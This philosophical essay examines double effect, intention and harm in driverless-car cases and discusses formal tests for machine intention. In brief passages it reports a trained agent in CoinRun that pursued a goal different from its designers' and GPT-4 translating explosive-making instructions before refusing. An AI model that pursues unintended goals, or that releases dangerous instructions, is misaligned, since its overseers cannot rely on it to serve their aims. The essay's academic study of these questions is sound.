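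People can intend an event under one description and not under another. In McMahan's example, a pilot intends to bomb the civilians in a city but not to bomb his cousins, because he doesn't know they are there. So even if stopping the lorry with an occupied car and crushing its occupant are the same event, intending the first does not automatically mean intending the second. The example doesn't fit Block exactly, because the rescuer knows that someone is in the car.

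Foot suggested that an agent also intends any harm that is close enough to what she literally aims at. This would probably cover the occupant's death in Block, but it might cover too much. McMahan imagines someone who can defend herself against a murderous attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends only to stop the attacker and that his death is a side effect. Yet burning a man to death seems at least as close to stopping him as crushing the occupant is to stopping the lorry. If we condemn the rescuer by a standard of closeness, we will probably have to condemn the defender by it too.

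Moschella's narrow account of intention withstands the problem of closeness, but she can condemn the push only as unfair, so her distinction between intended and foreseen harm does not explain Block. It may not explain terror bombing either. If a defender does not intend to injure an attacker when a stunning blow would have stopped him, then a terror bomber does not intend to kill civilians when it would be enough for them to appear dead. Moschella could still call the raid unfair, but she would have to treat the standard example of intended killing as merely foreseen.

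### Quinn's repair

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) proposed a version of double effect that doesn't depend on whether the death itself is intended. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because this serves the agent's purpose, and whether the victim is harmed as a result. He calls it direct agency if both are true, and indirect agency if the agent has no use for the victim or the use does no harm. This version is comparative because it requires a stronger justification for direct agency than for indirect agency.

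Quinn's version gives clear answers about the main cases. The terror bomber deliberately exposes civilians to his bombs because this is useful to him, even if he only needs them to seem dead. In Block, the rescuer involves the occupant in a fatal collision because he needs her weight. In Swerve, involving the person beside the road serves no purpose, so any harm to that person comes from indirect agency. The same would be true of the occupant's death in Block if her car were heavy enough to stop the lorry without her.

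Quinn gives a roughly Kantian reason for the distinction. Someone who acts in this direct way presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, which is offensive in addition to the harm. Scanlon similarly claims that people's bodies are not resources for everyone else, but he uses the claim to avoid relying on intention, while Quinn is explaining why intention matters.

Many harmless or justified acts also seem to count as direct agency. A court that summons a juror deliberately involves her in a trial and restricts her liberty. McMahan describes someone who asks his rich uncle to close the car windows in a storm, despite a one-in-a-million risk of lightning. Lightning strikes and kills the uncle. To exclude such cases, Quinn limits his principle to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent's intention. He says that direct agency makes such a violation harder to justify.

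Suppose the nephew makes the same request because he hopes that lightning will kill his uncle and leave him the inheritance. Under this restriction, Quinn's principle does not count against the request, because asking someone to close car windows does not violate his rights. McMahan thinks any account of why intention matters should condemn the second nephew and not the first. His objection does not affect Block, since pushing a woman's car in front of a lorry violates her rights on almost any view, but it suggests that Quinn has explained only part of the moral importance of intention.

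Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the distinction also separates cases that seem equally bad. In one case, a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books in a library, and we send Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry it away. In the other, Mary is working at the far end of the library, and we carry the bomb to her table and run. In both cases, Mary dies and the books survive. The first case is direct agency because we use Mary to move the bomb, and the second is indirect because her involvement doesn't help us save the books.

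The two acts do seem equally wrong, but perhaps only because no collection of books is worth Mary's life. Suppose instead that the bomb would otherwise kill five people, we could not warn Mary, and her table was the only other place to put it. Moving the bomb to her table then looks much like turning a trolley, which many people would permit, while tricking her into carrying it looks more like Block. Quinn's distinction is more plausible when the benefit is large enough to make the question difficult.

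Another of their examples is harder to answer. A terror bomber knows that his plane's final approach will create an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders he has destroyed the city. By then he can no longer prevent the bombs from falling. The illusion alone achieves his aim, so he has no use for the civilians and his agency seems indirect. But he is still killing a city full of people to frighten its government, and this seems no easier to justify than ordinary terror bombing.

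Quinn's version also seems to count some traditionally permitted acts as direct agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, deliberately using his body as a shield. Shelly Kagan observes that if someone else shoved him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. Quinn could reply that the soldier who jumps does not violate his own rights, whereas the person who shoves him does. That may be right, but it explains the difference by rights and consent rather than by whether the soldier's death is a side effect.

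### Loop and triple effect

All these accounts have trouble with Thomson's loop case, where the bystander needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley, and Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn it towards him. If she is right, the absolute version of double effect is wrong. The comparative version does not solve the problem on its own, because if saving five lives justifies using the man in the loop case, it should also justify pushing him off the footbridge, unless the cases differ in some other way.

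McMahan has never shared Thomson's reaction. He imagines that after turning the trolley, the bystander finds she can free the man in time. If the track did not loop back, she would clearly have to free him. In the loop case, she needs his body to stop the trolley, so she can save the five only by leaving him there. McMahan thinks she must free him anyway, and that if she must, it is hard to believe she was allowed to send the trolley towards him. For people who agree with him, the loop case is not evidence against double effect.

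Kamm wants to keep Thomson's verdict while still treating intention as important to an agent's plan. She distinguishes doing something in order to produce an effect from doing it because the effect will occur, and calls the resulting principle the doctrine of triple effect. According to Scanlon, she questions whether a person who acts only because something will happen must intend it.

Kamm gives the example of wanting to throw a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She would not throw it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel indebted to her, which is slightly unpleasant for them, and therefore to help. She throws the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. If they seemed too relaxed, she would not try to make them feel guilty.

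In the loop case, Kamm thinks the bystander turns the trolley to remove the threat that it will hit the five from the front. Turning it creates a new threat, because it will now come round behind them, but hitting the man will stop the trolley. On this view, the bystander acts because the trolley will hit the man, but doesn't intend it to hit him. Computer scientists have tried to automate the doctrine of double effect.

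The doctrine does not excuse pushing in Block. Turning the trolley takes it off the track where it was about to kill the five, but pushing the other car does nothing for them until the lorry hits it. The rescuer therefore cannot claim to push for some other purpose and merely rely on the collision to solve a problem the push creates. The man on the footbridge is in the same position as the car's occupant. Someone who accepts triple effect can therefore permit turning the trolley in the loop case and forbid the other two acts.

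It is doubtful, though, that the bystander has a separate purpose. If the man were not there, turning the trolley would give the five only a few more seconds to live, and she would have no reason to do it. A host who ends up cleaning alone, by contrast, has still had a party. Kamm can answer McMahan's version by saying that a bystander who refuses to free the man is keeping him there in order to stop the trolley, and so intends the harm. But that would permit one bystander to rely on the man's death and forbid another to ensure it, and this difference seems too small to justify a killing when both need the death equally.

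### Rights and paired cases

Stephen Kershnar and Robert Kelly argued in 2020 that double effect is either false or unimportant. According to Moschella, they start from the premise that people have strong moral rights. In the version of the principle they consider important, an act is right if it has a desirable result and the agent does not intentionally infringe a moral norm. These norms are rights, and Kershnar and Kelly think infringing a right is wrong whether or not the agent intends to.

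Kershnar and Kelly think the reply that rights themselves depend on intention leads to an infinite regress. If violating a right means intentionally infringing a norm, and that norm is itself a right, then explaining the norm requires referring to intentional infringement again, and so on.

Moschella answers that traditional double effect forbids intending harm to a basic good, such as someone's life, not intending to infringe a norm. She notes that people seldom intend to infringe a norm anyway, since a thief wants the money and not the breach of a rule. Her version avoids the regress because we can define death without mentioning rights. She adds that people can violate rights by unfairly accepting a side effect, so she can agree with Kershnar and Kelly that not every rights violation is intentional. Their argument therefore succeeds against the principle as they state it, but not against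 her version.

They also consider a weaker version, on which intentionally infringing a norm is worse than foreseeably infringing it when everything else is equal. They call it trivial, and Moschella agrees. That would be fair if the version only broke ties, but it is not fair to a comparative version such as Quinn's. If saving five people justifies one foreseen death but an intended death requires saving fifty, then whether the death is intended decides every case in between, including Block.

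Uwe Steinhoff disputes the evidence for double effect. He thinks the usual pairs of cases are biased because they differ in more than intention, and that people stop seeing a moral difference when everything else is the same. He uses Alexander Sarch's example of two arsonists. Alan is paid to burn down a house and knows that the person inside will die. Bobby is paid to kill that person by burning down the house. Both regret the death but want the money more. Sarch thinks they differ in culpability, but Steinhoff thinks they are equally bad.

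Moschella agrees with Steinhoff about the arsonists but points out that defenders of double effect have never said that every foreseen harm is easier to excuse than every intended one. Alan has no proportionate reason for accepting the death, and such callousness can be as bad as intending to kill. The case is therefore a counterexample to the view that intention always makes an act worse, but not to the traditional principle, which allows only some foreseen harms.

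In another of Steinhoff's pairs, someone pursuing a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian, either intending or merely foreseeing her death. Moschella objects that Steinhoff does not say what the cause is, or why nobody could have warned the pedestrian. She proposes a fairer pair, where a bystander turns a trolley away from five people and towards a politician whose policies he thinks are harmful. In one version he wants only to save the five, and in the other he also wants the politician dead. Moschella thinks only the first bystander acts rightly, and that the politician's widower would care about the difference.

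The widower probably would care, but Scanlon can explain that too. The second bystander's motive shows what kind of person he is, which may matter a great deal to the widower even if turning the trolley was permissible in both versions. If it was impermissible in the second, it seems he should have let five people die because he could not stop hating one person. McMahan would say that he should have turned the trolley only to save the five, but most people would still want him to turn it if he could not put his hatred aside. Moschella's pair of cases does not settle the dispute, and she says her own defence does not depend on intuitions.

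Di Nucci similarly argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the usual descriptions of the two bombers leave open whether their situations are identical and what else is in their minds, so something other than intention may explain why people judge them differently. McMahan's identical raids resolve the first doubt but not entirely the second, because readers may still imagine the terror bomber as crueller.

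The arsonists are also a poor test because a fee for arson comes nowhere near justifying a death, so the case would not show a difference in how much justification each man needs. A better test would keep everything except the intention the same and raise the number of lives saved until each killing seemed permissible. If the intended killing needed a larger number, that would support the comparative version. The absolute version would gain support only if no number seemed large enough to justify the intended killing.

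## Can a machine intend harm, and whose intention counts if it cannot?

Pilots, rescuers and bystanders have intentions, even if philosophers disagree about what they intend. It is less clear that a driverless car has any. This matters to defenders of double effect, but it need not matter to an act consequentialist, who judges a push by its outcome, whoever or whatever did the pushing. If a car intends nothing, it never causes an intended harm. Its act also has no object, since the object is what an agent chooses. Of the four conditions, applied literally, only proportionate reason would then remain, and the car could push in Block to save five lives. Nobody who accepts double effect wants that result, so they must either find the intention in someone else or show that the car has one.

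### An instrument of human wills

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas calls intention an act of the will, the power to want something because reason presents it as good. He asks whether animals intend anything, since they pursue food and run from danger. He answers that they do, but only in the loose sense in which an arrow tends towards its target. Nature directs animals through instinct, as an archer directs an arrow. To intend something in the strict sense, a being must be able to understand an end and direct itself towards it.

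By this standard, a driverless car resembles the arrow. It heads for an address because people built it to, and it does not see arriving there as good. It also lacks a conscience, which for Aquinas is the act of applying one's knowledge of right and wrong to what one is doing or has done. A program can check a manoeuvre against a list of prohibitions, and some computer scientists have written double effect in formal logic for this purpose. A Thomist would reply that the program does not judge the manoeuvre to be wrong, just as a spelling checker does not believe that a word is misspelt.

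The Vatican takes a similar view in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence issued by its offices for doctrine and for culture in January 2025. According to the note, only humans are truly moral agents, who decide freely, accept the consequences and have a conscience that calls them to do good and avoid evil. The note treats weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention as a grave ethical concern, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also repeats Pope Francis's demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

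Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical to artificial intelligence, and an encyclical carries more authority than a note of this kind. The stated subject of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is safeguarding the human person. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers.

The note's argument about weapons rests on the absence of human judgement, not on double effect, so it would seem to apply even to a weapon whose every strike satisfied the conditions of double effect. Francis's demand is slightly awkward if machines have no will, because something without a will cannot choose to kill anyone. Presumably he meant that people should not hand over the decision so completely that nobody makes it.

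Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue, without relying on theology, that machines are not agents. According to Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem*, they hold that an agent must act intentionally, which means acting for a reason, and that this requires beliefs or desires. They think that only conscious beings have beliefs or desires, and that machines will not be conscious in the near future. They place machine behaviour between deliberate human acts and earthquakes, but closer to earthquakes.

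If a landslide pushed an occupied car in front of a lorry and saved five people, we would be sorry for the occupant and glad about the five, but nobody would say that the landslide had done something wrong. Talbot and his colleagues similarly think that the best a machine can do is whatever has the best outcome. They do not conclude that people may always build such a machine, because someone who designs and deploys a machine that will kill a person seems to act as wrongly as if she had killed that person herself. They make an exception for some kinds of uncertainty.

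A programmer does not seem to be excused by the fact that, unlike an archer who can see his target, she will never meet the occupant of the car in Block. A man who rigs a shotgun to his front door intends to shoot whoever opens it, even if he has no idea who it will be. A programmer who writes a rule that makes the car push an occupied vehicle whenever this saves more people likewise plans to use whoever is inside.

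### Intention as a matter of function

Other philosophers think that Talbot and his colleagues ask too much of an agent. Christian List argues that a driverless car could have beliefs and act on them, as a company does. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard describes List as holding that neither the car nor the company has conscious experience. On this approach, an intention is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour. Several computer scientists have tried to define that part precisely.

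Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a rough idea: a person who does something intends an outcome if he would not have done it had it made no difference to that outcome. They turn this into a procedure. First, list the relevant events as variables and write equations for how each depends on the others. In Swerve, for instance, the five die if the car stays on course, and the one dies if it swerves. Next, specify how likely the agent thinks each version of the facts is and how much it values each result. Then take something the act would bring about, suppose that it will happen anyway, and see whether the agent still has a reason to act. The agent intends the outcome if

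value of the act ≤ value of the best alternative, with the outcome held as the act would have left it

The outcome must also satisfy this inequality on its own or belong to the smallest set of outcomes that does. Otherwise, any side effect would count as intended if someone listed it with the real goal.

Suppose that a car's program cares only about the number of deaths. In the original versions of both cases, one person dies if the car acts and five if it does not. The procedure gives these results:

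| Case | What will happen anyway | Deaths if the car acts | Deaths if it does not | Does it intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | The five survive | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Swerve | The one dies | 1 | 6 | No |
| Block | The five survive | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Block | The lorry hits the occupied car | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Block | The occupant dies | 1 | 6 | No |

So a program that only counts deaths and has no concept of a means still uses the collision as a means in Block, and does not use the roadside death in Swerve. A simpler test confirms this. In Block, the program would not push if hitting the occupied car no longer stopped the lorry, because pushing would only add a sixth death. In Swerve, it would still turn whether or not hitting the person there helped anyone.

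But according to the same table, the car does not intend the occupant's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result for Thomson's loop case, where the person who turns the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him. They then show that this result depends on how the model is set up. If the model has no separate variable for the collision, and its equations make the man's death the event that stops the trolley, the agent does intend his death. They think this second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

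This is the problem of closeness again, but now an engineer has to solve it by choosing variables. She could also split the collision into two events, "something heavy enough meets the lorry" and "the lorry crushes the occupant". The car would then intend only the first. A company that wanted to avoid accusations of intended harm would have good reason to prefer the more finely divided model. The mathematics usefully makes the choice visible, but someone still needs a moral reason to choose one model over the other.

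In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this definition in three steps, beginning with a single outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if her car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

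Next, the definition allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but she would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definition picks out the smallest set of outcomes that explains her gift, which excludes the newsletter the charity also sends her. Finally, the definition takes circumstances into account. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but one submarine never receives its signal and enters the minefield by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it.

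The last step corrects a fault that Ward and colleagues find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. For example, a program might recommend videos and score whenever the user keeps watching, and the user might sometimes fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only when she is asleep, because that is its best possible result, even though it cannot put her to sleep. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their own definition, an agent intentionally causes only what its decision actually causes in its own model of the world.

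### Testing a car for intentions

A complicated program's beliefs are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test based only on its behaviour. The tester makes an outcome certain and checks whether the program acts differently. If so, the program was acting at least partly to bring about that outcome.

A tester could try this on Block in a simulator. Suppose the driverless car pushes the occupied car in the ordinary version. The tester then adds a van that is about to shove the occupied car into the lorry's path anyway. If the driverless car now stays where it is, it intended the collision. Next, the tester removes the van and makes the occupant certain to die of a heart attack within the minute. If the driverless car still pushes, it was not pushing to bring about the occupant's death.

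The test matches the definition in terms of beliefs and values only if the program chooses the best option under every such change and abandons its original plan whenever the alternative is at least as good. The tester would miss the intention of a car that kept pushing after the van had made its push pointless. Ward and colleagues are unsure how far real systems meet these conditions, and one of their trials shows what can go wrong. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. That is at least as likely as the naive reading, that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Adding a van to a simulated crash could likewise change how the software classifies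 everything else on the road.

The test is also very broad. A thermostat that stops heating when the sun has warmed the room would seem to pass it. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent.

Whether intention in this thin sense matters morally depends on why intention is thought to matter. Finnis and Grisez appeal to how people's choices shape their wills and characters, and a thermostat has neither. Quinn's explanation applies more easily to machines because much of it concerns the victim. The occupant is in the collision because her weight is useful, whether a person or a program worked that out. But Quinn also finds it offensive for someone to presume that she is available for his purposes, and a program probably doesn't presume anything.

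### Intention in law

Courts must judge intention without an agreed theory of the mind. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been just a report of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably suggested that he meant it. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstances, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. American statutes on electronic contracts allow software to make agreements that nobody reviews, and the decision to use the software for such business supplies the intent.

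Gervais and Nay think the useful question is when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as enforcing a contract or awarding damages, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the system can "really" intend something. They would attribute its conduct to the people or companies behind it, much as the law makes employers answer for their employees, and they see no need to make the system a legal person. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. They say lawmakers can deal with such agents either by ascribing intentions to them or by holding people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

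This may work well for courts, but it gives little help to a defender of double effect, who wants to know whether the push was intended in order to decide whether it was wrong. On Gervais and Nay's account, whether the law calls the push intentional depends partly on who ought to be responsible for it. A defender who borrowed their notion of intent would be relying on a judgement about responsibility to decide what is permissible. They don't claim otherwise, since their subject is liability and they say that AI systems need not have any moral standing.

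### The designers' intentions

If the car is only an instrument, the obvious candidates for whose intentions count are its designers, who decided what it would do. Woollard warns against assuming that moral distinctions developed for human agents will apply unchanged when a machine stands between the designer and the harm. Killing someone is different from designing a machine that will kill someone, and anyone who claims that the two have the same moral importance has to argue for it.

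Woollard's main example is the distinction between doing and allowing harm, not the one between intending and foreseeing it. Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital soon. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach hospital in time. Woollard thinks Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on and let it hit Victor. The distinction protects Victor from being crushed for Bob's sake, and it protects Bob from having to give up his body or car whenever Victor needs them more.

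With a driverless car, the case for protecting people from harm holds up better than the case for protecting the agent from having to help others. Pedestrians still have bodies of their own, so they still need protection from being run over. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car should stop, even though the passenger will die. But an empty car has no life of its own to lead, so it has no obvious claim to be excused from a rescue. Requiring it to help could still ask too much of its programmers, for instance if they might face prosecution for an unjust killing. Once society had settled the legal and technical problems, it could reasonably make minimising deaths a condition of putting such cars on the road.

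The hospital case supports a constraint against doing harm rather than double effect. The pedestrian's death would be a side effect, as useless to the passenger as the death in Foot's gas example was to the patients. But Woollard notices that when the car has passengers, a rule requiring it to rescue others raises a question closer to double effect, because the car would carry the passengers' bodies into danger as part of something useful to other people, without requiring the passengers to do anything.

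Woollard holds that three things determine how the distinction applies and how much it matters. The first is how we conceive of the car's behaviour, including whether the car counts as an agent and whether some human counts as doing what it does. The second is what kinds of driverless cars people build and how they use them. Nyholm, for example, thinks that if people can adjust a car's settings and switch it off, its behaviour is part of a kind of collaboration under human supervision. The third is what programmers, manufacturers and owners expect, and what they must accept before the cars may go on the road. None of these is settled, and Woollard suspects that existing concepts may not determine a single answer. People may have to agree on new conventions, as they have for ordinary cars, where we say that the driver hit someone even if he only failed to brake.

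Quinn proposed that people do harm through an object exactly when they control it and intend what it does. Woollard gives a counterexample in each direction. If I could block a log rolling towards my enemy but leave it because I want him hurt, I have control and a bad intention, yet I only allow the harm. If my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too frightened to steer away, I do harm without intending it.

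Woollard expects similar difficulties for the other distinctions, and for intention they seem worse. A convention can settle that the manufacturer counts as having pushed the car in Block, just as a convention settles who scored an own goal. It is much harder to see how a convention could settle what the manufacturer was aiming at. There may also be nobody with the right intention. One engineer wrote the formula to save lives, another tested it to keep her job, the managers wanted sales and the owner wanted to get to work. (Researchers have surveyed how the public judges the engineers, but that is evidence about blame.)

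### Two programs that behave alike

Suppose two manufacturers sell driverless cars. One uses Tally, a program that minimises expected deaths. The other uses Rule, which never pushes an occupied vehicle into danger and minimises expected deaths among the remaining options. Both swerve in Swerve. In Block, Tally's designers have estimated that a push would cause a pile-up with 4.5 further expected deaths. Pushing would therefore result in 5.5 expected deaths in all, and leaving the lorry alone would result in five, so Tally does not push, and Rule does not either. After ten years on the road, the two programs have identical records.

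If machines are only instruments, neither program has intended anything, and any moral difference lies in the people who made them. Tally's makers, unlike Rule's, are prepared to have a stranger crushed as a means if that would save more people. On Finnis's view of how choices shape character, Tally's makers have already made their own characters worse, even though their cars have never pushed anyone. This criticism is at least coherent, but it would be strange to tell the people on the crossing that one car wrongs them and the other does not.

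On a functional account, whether the two programs have the same intentions depends on how far their behaviour matches. If the tester removes the danger of a pile-up, Tally pushes and Rule does not, which shows that they had different reasons for holding back. But if the two programs would do the same thing in every situation anyone could devise, Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would have to give both the same intentions, whatever the programmers wrote in the comments beside the code. A Thomist could take this as proof that the test misses what matters, while a functionalist could take it as proof that the programs' intentions do not differ.

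People who look to the designers' intentions face Thomson's complaint about the pilot. It would be odd for a regulator deciding whether to license Tally to ask its designers what they had in mind. But she has good reason to read the code, because better brakes on the surrounding cars could reduce the estimate of further deaths from 4.5 to two, and Tally would then start pushing after its next update. She can therefore care about the difference without deciding whether intention itself makes an act wrong. A consequentialist regulator would also want to know about the change, but she might welcome it.

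### A policy that nobody specified

People chose what to put in Tally and Rule. Suppose instead that a company trains its car by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and a scoring system rewards or penalises the results. The company sets a large penalty for every death. After millions of simulated crashes, the car has learned to push in Block. No engineer wrote a rule about pushing or ever thought of such a case.

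If only human beings can have intentions, nobody intended the collision, and the remaining questions are whether the company took due care and had a proportionate reason for accepting the risk. Those questions matter, but this view treats the makers of identical rules differently. The programmer who wrote the pushing rule by hand planned to use the occupant, while the company that trained the same rule into its car did not. A company could therefore avoid intending harm by not looking closely at what its software had learned.

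A Thomist can reply that deliberate ignorance is itself a fault, and that the company's position changes when its testers discover the pushing. If it then releases the car, it at least foresees the deaths, but it may still not intend them. The company wants a safe car, and would be just as pleased if no car ever met a lorry in this way. Its knowledge makes it responsible for the deaths, but they are not necessarily a means to its goal.

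Learned behaviour suits the functional account better, because the tester does not need to know what anyone specified. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained software to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the software ignored the coin and continued to the right. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin. Software trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them. So a learned system can pursue a goal different from its designers', and a test can reveal this. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with their goals through repeated failures and devised negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed.

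The functional account also has a problem, because it makes intention depend on what the system represents. Both groups of computer scientists discuss a man called Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, since he did not know who it was and did not mean to hit anyone. A trained network might likewise represent an occupied car no differently from any other heavy obstacle. It would then intend to put an obstacle in front of the lorry but not to involve a person. The worse a car is at recognising people, the fewer intended harms it would commit, and a defender of double effect can't want that from a safety standard.

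The designers' intentions are no easier to find, since they intended only a low score for deaths. Woollard's point about conditions for using the roads is most helpful here. Regulators could require a company to search its learned policy for cases like Block and either remove the pushing or approve it in writing. A company that approved it would have adopted the plan as its own, much like the programmer who wrote the rule by hand. Alternatively, regulators could prohibit software that saves people by driving an occupied car into the path of danger. They could enforce this in a simulator by checking what stops the lorry, as Scanlon's explanation suggests, without establishing what anyone intended. A defender of double effect might be happy with this rule, but it could be justified without double effect.

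## Spreading risk across groups of people

A ban on pushing occupied cars into danger would hardly ever change what a driverless car does, because cases like Block are very rare. But a car makes hundreds of small choices about speed and position on every journey, and each one makes a crash slightly more or less likely and affects who would be hurt. A car that moves out to give a cyclist more room, for instance, takes its own passenger closer to oncoming traffic. Some experimental planning software already calculates risks like these, and its programmers have to decide how the car should use the figures.

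### Three ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road and can overtake in one of three positions. Close is nearest to the cyclist. Middle gives the cyclist more room but takes the car towards the oncoming lane. Wide takes the car partly into that lane, where a collision could kill the passenger and throw the car back onto the cyclist. The figures below are invented and give the expected deaths per ten million passes.

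| Position | Cyclists | Passengers | Total | Larger risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 12 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Middle | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Wide | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 0 |

A car that minimises total expected deaths will choose Close. A car that minimises the largest individual risk, as Leben's algorithm does, will choose Middle. A car that makes the two risks as equal as possible will choose Wide.

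Wide is a strange choice because Middle is safer for both cyclists and passengers. Moving from Middle to Wide kills one more cyclist and five more passengers, and the only gain is that the two groups die in equal numbers. Philosophers call this objection to equality the levelling-down objection.

Few egalitarians think only equality matters, so a programmer might start with total deaths and add a penalty of *w* deaths for each death in the gap. The scores are then 14 + 10*w* for Close, 16 + 4*w* for Middle and 22 for Wide. The car takes the lowest score, so it chooses Close if *w* is below one-third, Middle if *w* is between one-third and 1.5, and Wide if *w* is higher. A strong enough preference for equality therefore still leads the car to choose Wide, which is worse for both people than Middle.

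She can avoid this by giving extra weight to whoever is at greater risk, instead of penalising the gap. If she counts the larger risk *k* times, the scores are 12*k* + 2 for Close, 10*k* + 6 for Middle and 11*k* + 11 for Wide. Middle beats Close once *k* is more than two, and Wide never wins, because both of its risks are higher than Middle's.

That leaves a disagreement about Close and Middle. Choosing Close saves four passengers but kills two more cyclists. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise the number of crashes could shift danger from people inside vehicles to more vulnerable people outside them, so fewer crashes do not always mean fairer outcomes.

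A consequentialist can reply that cyclists and passengers are often the same people on different days. Someone who is the cyclist in half of these encounters and the passenger in the other half has an average risk of 7 in ten million per encounter with Close and 8 with Middle. Anyone who is the passenger more than a third of the time is safer if all cars choose Close. But, like Gogoll and Müller's argument, this reply fails for people who are never the passenger, such as some children who cycle to school, because their risk is 12 in ten million with Close and 10 with Middle.

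### What double effect adds

The car's makers do not aim at anyone's death, whichever of the three positions the car takes. Overtaking is permissible in itself, and neither the passenger nor the cyclist has to be hurt for the car to get past. So the first three conditions of double effect allow Close, Middle and Wide. The remaining requirements are proportionate reason and the duty to reduce foreseen harm.

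The duty to reduce harm rules out Wide, since the car can get past equally well in Middle with less danger to both people. It also gives the programmer a reason to look for options that are not in the table. Suppose the car could stay behind the cyclist until the road widens, which takes 20 seconds and leads to three cyclist deaths and one passenger death per ten million encounters. Over those encounters, waiting would save ten lives compared with Close and add 200 million seconds, or a little over six years, to the passengers' travel time. Saving that time is not a proportionate reason for ten deaths. A consequentialist would reach the same conclusion, since ten deaths are much worse than six years of sitting in slow traffic.

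If waiting is impossible, double effect gives little help in choosing between Close and Middle. Walzer's view that agents should accept some extra risk to protect others seems to favour Middle, because the passenger benefits from overtaking and the cyclist does not. But the engineers, not the passenger, chose the car's position, and they are not in the car. Moschella's Golden Rule test doesn't settle the choice either. The engineers might reject Close if they imagine their own children on the bicycle, and reject Middle if they imagine them in the back seat. They can use the test to notice that they are favouring their customers, but not to decide how to balance the two risks once they have stopped doing so.

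Double effect rules out some reasons for choosing a position. For example, a company might have its cars always pass in Close to frighten cyclists off the roads, so that its cars can travel faster. The danger to cyclists is part of its plan. A defender of double effect would condemn this company but might accept another that chose Close to protect its passengers, even though the same number of people die. The first company could say it needs only the fear and not the danger, so the problem of closeness comes up here too. A consequentialist would object to the plan only if it had bad effects, such as discouraging people from cycling.

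### Constraints when nobody is certain

Consequentialists need no special rule for small risks, since a smaller probability of harm means a smaller expected harm. Absolute constraints are harder to apply to risk. Suppose a car must never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, explains why this constraint doesn't settle which risks the car may take. If it covers only acts that are certain to kill, the car may take a 99 per cent risk of killing someone, but if it covers every act that might kill, the car can't drive at all.

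D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a safe AI system cannot be one that never harms anyone, because every action affects many later events and we should expect some of them to involve harm. D'Alessandro requires only that the system not harm people "unduly", and leaves it to engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what that means.

The obvious solution, a threshold on the risk of each act, doesn't limit the total risk of many acts. Suppose the car may not do anything with more than a two-in-a-million chance of killing someone. It may use Close, with a chance of about 1.4 in a million, or Middle, with about 1.6, but not Wide, with 2.2. If the company's fleet makes ten million passes in Close, we should expect 14 deaths, and if the passes are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than one in a million. Each pass is under the threshold,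 but if we treat the release of the software as a single act, that act is far over it.

Defenders of double effect can avoid much of this problem. Their absolute prohibition covers only intended harm. Nobody intends to hit the cyclist, so they ask whether there is a proportionate reason to take the small risks of overtaking. They can obey the prohibition without first calculating the chance that something will go wrong.

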